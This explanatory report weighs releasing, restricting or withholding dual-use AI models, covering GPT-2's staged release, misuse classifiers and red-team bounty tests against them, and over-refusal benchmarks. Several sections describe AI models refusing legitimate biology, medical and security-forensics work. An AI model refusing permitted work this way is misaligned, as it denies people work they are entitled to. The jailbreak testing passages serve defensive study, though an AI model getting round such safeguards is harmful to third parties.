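# Whether to withhold a general-purpose AI model when making it safe would also block legitimate uses

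## The choice between releasing, restricting and withholding a model

A general-purpose AI model is trained on large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, including writing software, explaining a blood test and planning a laboratory experiment. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable of these models and mostly sell access to them over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. In both cases, the developer first has to decide whether to release the model at all, and to whom. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages while it watched for harm. The decision has become much harder since, mainly because the abilities that help a vaccine researcher or a network defender also help someone who wants to start an epidemic or break into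 that network.

Specialists call this property dual use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. In computer security, Anderljung and Hazell's *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) notes that a criminal might ask how best to hack a given network, but so might a professional looking for holes to close. The developer usually lacks the context to tell whether such a request is legitimate. A safeguard, meaning any measure that makes a released model harder to misuse or less likely to misbehave, will therefore stop some legitimate work along with the misuse. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

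### Four options

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. For the decision itself, four options are enough:

- Open release: everyone gets the model with no safeguards, or with none that would hold up a determined user. Publishing the weights comes close to this even when the developer has built safeguards in, since a skilled user can remove them.
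- Release with safeguards: anyone who signs up or pays can use the model (a general release), but safeguards limit its riskier abilities. The main one is the classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, and often hands a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The term for this is fallback.
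- Vetted access: the developer gives the model, or its riskier functions, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.
- Withholding: the developer has a finished model and does not make it available for general use, though a few partners may get it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, for want of adequate safeguards. In late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of all its new frontier models.

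Vetted access becomes more like withholding as fewer people are admitted. A programme open to any qualified biologist is clearly vetted access, while a model available only to a dozen chosen partners is withheld from nearly everyone else.

### A simple model of the choice

Let B be the benefit of releasing the model without safeguards, and H the expected harm this would add, measured in the same units over the same period. Safeguards remove a share d of the benefit and prevent a share s of the harm. If withholding the model has a value of zero, release without safeguards is worth B − H, and release with them is worth B(1 − d) − H(1 − s).

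Releasing a model with safeguards is better than withholding it when the benefit that survives the safeguards, B(1 − d), exceeds the harm that gets past them, H(1 − s). It is better than releasing the model without safeguards when the harm the safeguards prevent, sH, exceeds the benefit they destroy, dB.

To illustrate the conditions with invented numbers, suppose that B = 100 and H = 300, so that unguarded release is worth −200, and that safeguards remove a fifth of the benefit (d = 0.2). If they prevent 70% of the harm (s = 0.7), release keeps 80 units of benefit and lets through 90 of harm. The net is −10, and the developer should withhold the model. If they prevent 80%, the harm falls to 60, the net is +20, and the developer should release it. The break-even point is about 73%, so a modest improvement in the safeguards can reverse the decision. If the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm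 but remove half the benefit, the net is 50 − 60 = −10, and the developer should withhold the model.

Anderljung and Hazell derive the second condition differently. They multiply a value ratio (the harm of the misuses divided by the value of the uses, H/B) by a targetedness ratio (how much an intervention reduces misuse relative to use, s/d), and the product exceeds one exactly when sH exceeds dB. (Their prose inverts the targetedness ratio, but their formula states it correctly.) The product tests whether to add safeguards, and a model can pass that test easily and still be unfit for release. In the first case above, the safeguards prevent 210 units of harm and remove only 20 units of benefit, but the developer should still withhold the model.

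Vetted access reaches fewer people, so its benefit and harm are both small. If the benefit is 30 and the harm is 5, the net of +25 beats withholding, unguarded release, and the best result so far for guarded release (+20). Guarded release does better than vetted access only once its safeguards stop about 82% of the harm.

A developer can also combine the two. In the +20 case the safeguards remove 20 units of benefit, and a vetting scheme that restores half of that is worthwhile if it adds less than 10 units of harm. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes such a combination. The company releases its Fable models to the general public with professional biology and drug development blocked, while an access programme set up with the US government lets approved life scientists use the more permissive Mythos models.

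### What a filter costs when misuse is rare

A classifier can make a false positive, blocking a harmless request, or a false negative, letting a harmful one through. Developers who worry more about false negatives often set the boundary to include a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless.

When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that users send 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. On average it stops 9.5 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,050 harmless requests for each harmful one, even though it classifies about 99% of all requests correctly. If misuse were ten times rarer, the ratio would be about ten times worse. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell thought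 that filters on image generators would most likely produce many more false positives than true positives.

Whether a ratio of 1,050 to one is acceptable depends on the stakes. A false positive may mean only that a student gets one weaker answer from the fallback model. The filter is well worth using if the harmful request was a real step towards an epidemic, but probably not if it would have produced one more mediocre phishing email. The filter also prevents a smaller share of the harm than the 95% of harmful requests it catches, because a blocked attacker can rephrase, find a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) or go to another supplier.

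The average also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly blocked. Suppose all 10,000 false positives come from biologists, who send 20,000 of the million requests. Half of the biologists' requests are then blocked, though the average is still 1%. The value of d isn't 1% either, because d measures lost benefit rather than blocked requests. If the biologists' 2% of requests provided 30% of the model's total benefit, blocking half of them would make d about 0.15.

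This concentration has been observed. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found that two Claude models refused about a third of a set of legitimate biology questions, while two rival models refused none. This may be partly because safeguards react to vocabulary. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, found that refusals depend on the surface wording of a request, so a routine task with a flagged word can be refused while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file gets through.

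### What is hard to know

H is the hardest of the four quantities to define and measure. It counts only the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models, which the field calls marginal risk. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model, H is close to zero, however alarming the model's answers look. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes also comparing open release with a more restricted one, and warns against assuming that the restricted version is safe, since its own safeguards can fail. Despite agreement on the concept, most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

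Marginal reasoning can also fail when each new model adds only a little risk, because a long series of such models can add up to a danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog, and proposes first setting a tolerable level of total risk and then measuring each increase against it. This is difficult because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out, historical data are sparse or absent for rare and severe harms, and developers' safety frameworks often omit, or leave implicit, how to add up risks as different as cyberattacks and the erosion of trust.

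The most careful estimates of part of H are very uncertain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a single scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The calculation multiplies six factors, including how many people have the skill, how many would try, and how many would die if an outbreak took hold. Righetti estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI help. The figure would rise to 14,000, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000, if AI systems became good enough to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack and nobody took further precautions. This estimate is for AI systems in general reaching that capability, so one more such model would add less harm once others are available.

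Experts also misjudge the inputs to such calculations. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters and specialists beforehand to predict the results. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with access to language models to complete all three core tasks, against 12% of those with the internet alone. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists, who had the most relevant knowledge, were the furthest off. The forecasting error is a more durable finding than the trial result, because the trial used models from the summer of 2025. The result is poor evidence that current models are harmless, and Anthropic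 judged in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help.

Uncertainty this large means that any of the four options could be best. The table changes only H and keeps the earlier assumptions (B = 100, d = 0.2, s = 0.8, and vetted access with a benefit of 30 and a sixtieth of the harm).

| Option | H = 20 | H = 100 | H = 300 | H = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded release | **+80** | 0 | −200 | −2,900 |
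| Release with safeguards | +76 | **+60** | +20 | −520 |
| Vetted access | +29.7 | +28.3 | **+25** | −20 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The harm in the last column is 150 times that in the first, a smaller spread than Righetti's. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gets a similar result from a more elaborate model of four release policies for dual-use models, ranging from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy comes out best for some plausible-looking inputs, and how often depends heavily on the ranges the analyst allows. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of the cases Commey tried with narrow ranges and in 32.3% with wide ones.

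Commey's main point is about time, which the B and H model leaves out. Withholding delays only those who cannot get a comparable ability another way. A state agency may be able to steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital's security staff cannot. In that case, withholding delays defenders longer than the attackers it is aimed at, and the table's value of zero for withholding is too high.

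In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about security flaws. They favour giving defenders a model first, because a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides the model on the same day leaves that disadvantage in place. Commey adds that defenders gain a real head start only if they deploy their fixes before attackers find a substitute for the model and before its public release.

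The other quantities are easier to estimate than H, but nobody knows them well. A developer can test s by paying people to attack its safeguards, though such tests cannot reveal methods that attackers invent later. B is hard to estimate because it is broad and diffuse. A developer can count blocked requests to estimate d, but this count leaves out work that researchers never attempted because the tool had refused their earlier requests. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the rate at which safeguards block legitimate defensive work and the time it takes to get an exception.

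### Who bears the costs

Each option harms different people. Blunt safeguards first hurt specialists whose subject lies near the danger, then the patients or customers they would have served. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Commey recounts that its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and that the commercial models they tried first refused, apparently because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. Withholding a model harms a wider range of people, since it also deprives users in fields where the model poses no danger.

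When a release goes wrong, the victims are mostly people who never used the model. Restrictions can also affect these people, for better or worse. Anderljung and Hazell note that shutting academics out of the newest models would weaken society's ability to scrutinise them, but that preventing misuse can benefit everyone, as spam filters have done for email.

The developer bears only part of the consequences of its choice, and its own interests can push it toward restriction or release. In Commey's account, a company that sells controlled access keeps its subscription revenue and its hold on customers whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, and it does not bear the loss when outsiders cannot do defensive work. It may therefore restrict too much. A company that gains from wide adoption, or from undercutting a competitor's product, may release too freely, because misuse harms third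 parties whose losses it does not cover.

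## GPT-2 in 2019, released in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, but given an opening sentence, the model could write a page or more of coherent prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. The announcement post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the harms OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, and held back the full model, the training data and the training code.

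OpenAI called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It first described the plan as staged release in May, meaning that it would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper, code for generating text |
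| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, the updated report |

The concern had grown inside the company during 2018. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, describes a senior employee generating fake news about Brexit and sharing the samples with alarmed colleagues. Some people had urged the company not to release the model before the US midterm elections. Staff also expected other laboratories to publish similar models in the usual way, and wanted to change that practice before it mattered more.

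### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might.

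Kreps and McCain then tested stories that no person had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a report on a seized North Korean cargo ship, and software stripped out stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read a story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The study used a single news story, and it could not show whether such text would change anyone's vote or make a campaign cheaper to run.

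OpenAI cited the small gap in credibility between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. The boiling-frog comparison applies to this reasoning because OpenAI considered only the latest increase, measured from a baseline it had set itself by releasing the 774-million-parameter version in August. Credibility rose 0.84 points from the May release to the full model, more than four times the increase OpenAI cited.

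*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the release, describes a simple detector tested on equal amounts of GPT-2 and human text. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. A more elaborate detector reached about 95% on the full model, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. As with misuse filters, even a low error rate produces many false alarms when the target is rare. If only 1,000 of a million posts are machine-written, a detector with the same error rate on human and machine text wrongly flags 49,950 human posts at 95% accuracy and 999 at 99.9%.

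Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing, and found that the models soon produced text in keeping with each ideology. A detector built for another model missed most of this output but almost never mislabelled human writing as machine-written. The researchers therefore argued that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would justify suspicion. That holds only if the detector's error rate on human text is well below 1%, and their sample was small.

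OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Its staff found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. They found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. This was reasonable evidence only about misuse by amateurs because, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, the method could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminal groups.

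### Why release in steps

The argument for staged release is that a developer can learn how harmful a model is before making a final decision. Suppose the benefit is 100, as in the earlier model, and the added harm is equally likely to be 20 or 300. Releasing the full model at once yields +80 or −200, an average of −60, so a developer who can only release or withhold should withhold. Now suppose the developer can first release a small version with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. This loses 6 units on average, but if it reveals the true harm, the developer can release the full model only when the harm is low. The full release then adds 40 on average, for a total of 40 − 6 = +34.

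That gain disappears if the harm doesn't show up between stages. If the trial misses a real danger half the time, the average falls to −16, and the developer should have withheld the model. With these numbers, the trial has to catch the danger about two-thirds of the time. GPT-2's stages were about three months apart, which is long enough to see whether forum users are building spam tools, but a covert state campaign might go undetected for far longer. In a 2023 review of release methods, Solaiman found no standard interval between stages and judged that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks to years.

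Findings from a small version may also not hold for a larger one. OpenAI found that detectors trained on text from smaller versions did worse on text from larger ones, while training in the other direction worked well. It had partly allowed for this by publishing samples from all four sizes in May, so that outsiders could work on detecting the full model's text without access to it.

A staged release also depends on someone being willing to act on bad results. OpenAI wrote in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan for the full model, but it did not say which findings would be enough. In the same post, it said that the credibility results had made it more cautious and that detectors were less accurate than it thought necessary, but it still released that version. OpenAI was judging the evidence while also wanting to publish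 the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering result.

Finally, the steps are useful only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model, and this was the condition that failed for GPT-2. Once someone else publishes one, stopping prevents little harm, and there is little left to decide using the trial's findings.

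### Copying GPT-2

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that a competent group could train an equivalent model in a month with about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard expected a copy within a few months and thought the pause was worthwhile because it gave people time to prepare.

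Copies came at about that pace:

- In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news. They released the smaller versions and the training code, and sent the largest version to researchers who asked by email.
- In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a copy of the full model and a plan to publish it. Leahy held it back after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the direct harm would be small but that a norm of caution was worth protecting for later, more dangerous systems. The copy turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.
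- In August, two days after OpenAI released its 774 million version, two master's students at Brown University published a 1.5 billion parameter copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that the students had no prior experience in language modelling.
- In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, which users could steer more easily.

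All four projects used Google's cloud computing, which Google gave to the students for free. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that Google had a commercial reason to do this, since research on large models advertised its chips. A developer that stages its release may therefore need computing suppliers to cooperate, as well as rival laboratories.

Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated. The chip maker NVIDIA published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the weights. Shevlane calls the result a partial success because it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2.

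OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could reproduce its work, but argued that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to talk. By November, larger models were already public, and OpenAI said it was finishing the original plan to provide a test case of a full staged release. That was a fair reason to publish, but the final release could no longer reveal much about GPT-2's own risks. A senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

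### Two other objections

Many researchers objected that OpenAI had shut out the people best placed to find defences. Apart from OpenAI's partners, researchers got each version only when the general public did. Howard thought the most likely serious attacker was a foreign government, which could easily pay for its own copy, while small organisations trying to defend themselves could not. Grover's lead author argued that withholding was more dangerous than release because defenders would have no defence when adversaries built better generators.

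OpenAI's results weaken one part of this argument. The Grover team believed that the best detector of generated text was the generator, but OpenAI did better with a detector built on a model not designed to generate text. A defender could train such a detector on published samples. But the restriction also had a drawback that OpenAI seems to have underestimated. The Grover team sought access and found the terms too narrow for its research, and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 but got no access. Both groups then built their own models.

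OpenAI replied that each additional partner raised the chance of a leak. Its agreements barred commercial use, required an update every four weeks, and gave OpenAI 30 days to review a manuscript, which it could block only on safety grounds. OpenAI found it slow to negotiate each agreement separately and suggested vetting researchers once for several models, an early version of vetted access.

Many academics in the field also accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, saying that GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of an earlier model and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to make it look special. Shevlane points out that this suspicion is hard to avoid, because a laboratory that warns of a new danger is also claiming credit for a new ability. The senior employee did describe the decision as partly symbolic, a chance to "take a stance" while the stakes were low. OpenAI seems to have wanted attention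 for the norm as well as the model, though this doesn't show that its concern was insincere.

The warning's timing now looks wrong. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 by then. He also quoted Jack Clark, who worked on the release, comparing such forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

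### From stages to interfaces

OpenAI had no working filter to block misuse of GPT-2, because anyone who downloaded the model ran it on their own machine, and a fake news story can be worded just like a real one. The licence asked users to behave responsibly and label generated text, but OpenAI probably could not have enforced this. Solaiman and colleagues thought it difficult or impossible to eliminate misuse without giving up some of the flexibility that made a language model useful. OpenAI could therefore choose only which size of model to publish and when, and releasing a smaller model, or releasing it later, reduced the benefits as well as the harms.

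OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, removed that constraint in 2020. The company kept the weights on its own servers and let users send requests through an interface, so it could watch how people used the model, cut off abusers and add safeguards later. A developer can revoke access to an interface but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Outside researchers could study GPT-3 more easily than they had GPT-2. GPT-3 was about ten times as expensive to train, so most students could not afford to train a copy.

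Much of the industry took the same route. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes the new practice as securing a model and then releasing it. Developers paid people to attack their models before launch, trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and published safety evaluations. Meta was an exception in releasing its LLaMA models openly rather than through an interface. Most leading developers continued to secure and then release their models until April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

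## Experiments on how precise misuse filters can be

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can put a filter between the model and its users. Whether it can release the model depends largely on whether the filter stops most misuse (a high s in the earlier model) without blocking much legitimate use (a low d). Anthropic has published detailed experiments on this question, and in 2026 several outside groups measured how released models treat requests from biologists and security staff.

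### Building and tuning a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a filter, starting with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. In the published example, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The allowed list includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of fireworks. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as forging an identity card, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content.

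The list becomes a working filter in four steps:

1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests for every category on both lists, and answers to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known types of jailbreak.
3. Engineers train a language model on the labelled examples, plus a pool of ordinary harmless text, to score how likely a text is to be forbidden.
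4. They choose a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it.

In the original design, one classifier scores the request. A second scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score crosses the threshold.

Adding examples from the allowed list made the classifiers more than 40% better at stopping attacks, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can run at a stricter setting without blocking it.

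Moving the threshold trades missed harm against false positives, as these invented numbers show:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 10% |

A developer that wants a wide safety margin picks a low threshold and accepts the false positives in the last column. Only a better classifier can catch more attacks and reduce false positives at once. Sharma and colleagues first limited false positives, allowing at most 0.5 percentage points extra on longer conversations and 5% on two harder sets of harmless requests. They then searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. The company therefore chose how many false positives to tolerate, and the share of attacks caught depended on that choice.

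### What happened when people attacked the filters

The 2025 paper tested two systems. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. No report contained answers to all ten at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, the best single report contained five answers, and the best tester obtained six across all their reports.

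The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have sold it.

The second system used better training and smaller classifiers, and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a large set of computer-generated attacks, against 14% for the same model relying on its training alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. But no paid attackers tested it, so in 2025 Anthropic had shown that one system was strict under human attack and that a different one was precise. Engineers also applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list, which lowered refusals to about 1.74%. This version resisted a sample of the testers' recorded attacks better than the prototype had, but those attacks were designed to beat the prototype, so this is weaker evidence than a test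 with new attacks would be.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on a single system. They first found that the original design missed some harm that is visible only when the request and the answer are read together. They replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer in context. This was safer but used 50% more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to that classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's own internal activity. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic and adds almost no compute, because the model produces that activity anyway.

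| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious breaches found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Joint classifier, two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious breach here if it obtained more than five of eight forbidden answers in half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none got all eight answers.

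The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge from a single breach. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The two-stage system would have produced about 1.7, which is too close to one to show a difference. The new design also explains less of the fall in refusals than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the original design already refused only 0.073%.

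A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak also gives only an upper bound on s. No bounty hunter found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system may have similar gaps. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but the paper does not report their results.

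### Why the average refusal rate says little about specialists

Refusals can be rare on average but common for specialists, like the biologists in the earlier example. The 2025 paper allows a rough check. Its chemical weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on all traffic, but by 3.4 points on conversations about chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

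Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that classifiers interpret advanced chemistry poorly. Better models should help. Saving money may have the opposite effect, since Cunningham and colleagues report that their cheap probe flagged more harmless science requests when used alone.

Early benchmarks of over-refusal did not cover specialists' questions. XSTest has 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts of this kind. Among the 32 models tested on it, those that blocked more toxic requests also refused more harmless ones. Newer benchmarks focus on biology.

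In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Experts wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer, many of them deliberately close to being ones it should refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts but refused far fewer of the dangerous ones, in one case only 5.6%.

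The results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are more encouraging. Between May and July 2026, its refusals of dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless prompts barely changed. None of its refusals came from a filter outside the model in May, but nearly all of them did by July. Moderate strictness therefore seems to affect ordinary biology users very little, though the Claude figures suggest that adding the twenty points between Gemini's level and Claude's would affect them more. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous prompts in July than in May, by 15 and 12 points respectively, so a measurement of s can go out of date within weeks. All these prompts were direct questions, with no attempt at a jailbreak.

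A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing more of everything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design tasks written in sets of three. The wording within each set was nearly the same, and only the target changed: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous germ, or one from a tightly regulated germ or toxin. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper also scored how well each model told the groups apart using Youden's J, the share of risky cases flagged minus the share of harmless cases flagged. Grok 4.20 had the best score but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without catching more of the risky prompts, so its additional refusals fell on harmless work.

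Refusals are no more precise when agents do whole tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* compares 61 tasks adapted from published research with 46 invented ones that hide a hazard, often in an attached data file. Sixteen combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hidden hazards. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91), and most combinations refused the legitimate tasks more often. Tightening such a filter would mostly add false positives. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks before the model considered them, and the model declined another 4%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) also records a later product refusing medical board-exam material.

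These benchmarks define a correct refusal differently, which limits what any of them can show about d. Marshall and colleagues classify 149 dual-use virology prompts as ones to refuse, but only for the general public, and recommend that verified scientists get answers. Blocking a virologist's question therefore raises the model's score. RefusalBench's riskiest group includes designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. *BioSecBench-Refusal* classifies a very similar task, with cobra venom as the target, as legitimate because it resembles developing an antivenom.

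### Limiting the answer instead of refusing

OpenAI has tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained to judge requests can respond differently depending on their wording, even when the information sought is equally dangerous. OpenAI's o3 gave full details when asked about an electrical circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused a blunter request for the same figures.

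OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the safety of its answers. One grader scores how far an answer complies with the safety policy, from 0 to 1, another scores how helpful it is, and the reward is the product of the two scores. If a full but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2, and a general answer without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within the rules, which OpenAI calls a safe completion.

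Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and 620 prompts about biological risk. Of two models that differed only in this training, the one that had it gave biological answers that were equally safe and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was also 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts, although the two models differ in many other ways. Graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers, against 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also preferred the new approach.

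How much this lowers d depends on who is asking. The helpfulness score gives credit for constructive alternatives, which suit a curious student better than a professional. GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnics question left out every figure and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers. A licensed technician who needed the numbers would be little better off than after a refusal. Partial answers also complicate measurement, because a simple count of refusals misses cases where a model hedges and then helps. Half of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench sometimes did this with risky prompts. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a benchmark of 150 cybersecurity requests, separates limited help from full compliance, refusal and blocks by the provider's filter.

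Safe completions do not replace classifiers either. They are a form of training, and the model in Anthropic's 2025 experiment blocked only 14% of attacks when it relied on training alone. OpenAI also runs a two-stage filter on GPT-5, and the first stage checks whether the conversation is about biology.

### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter than weapons chemistry

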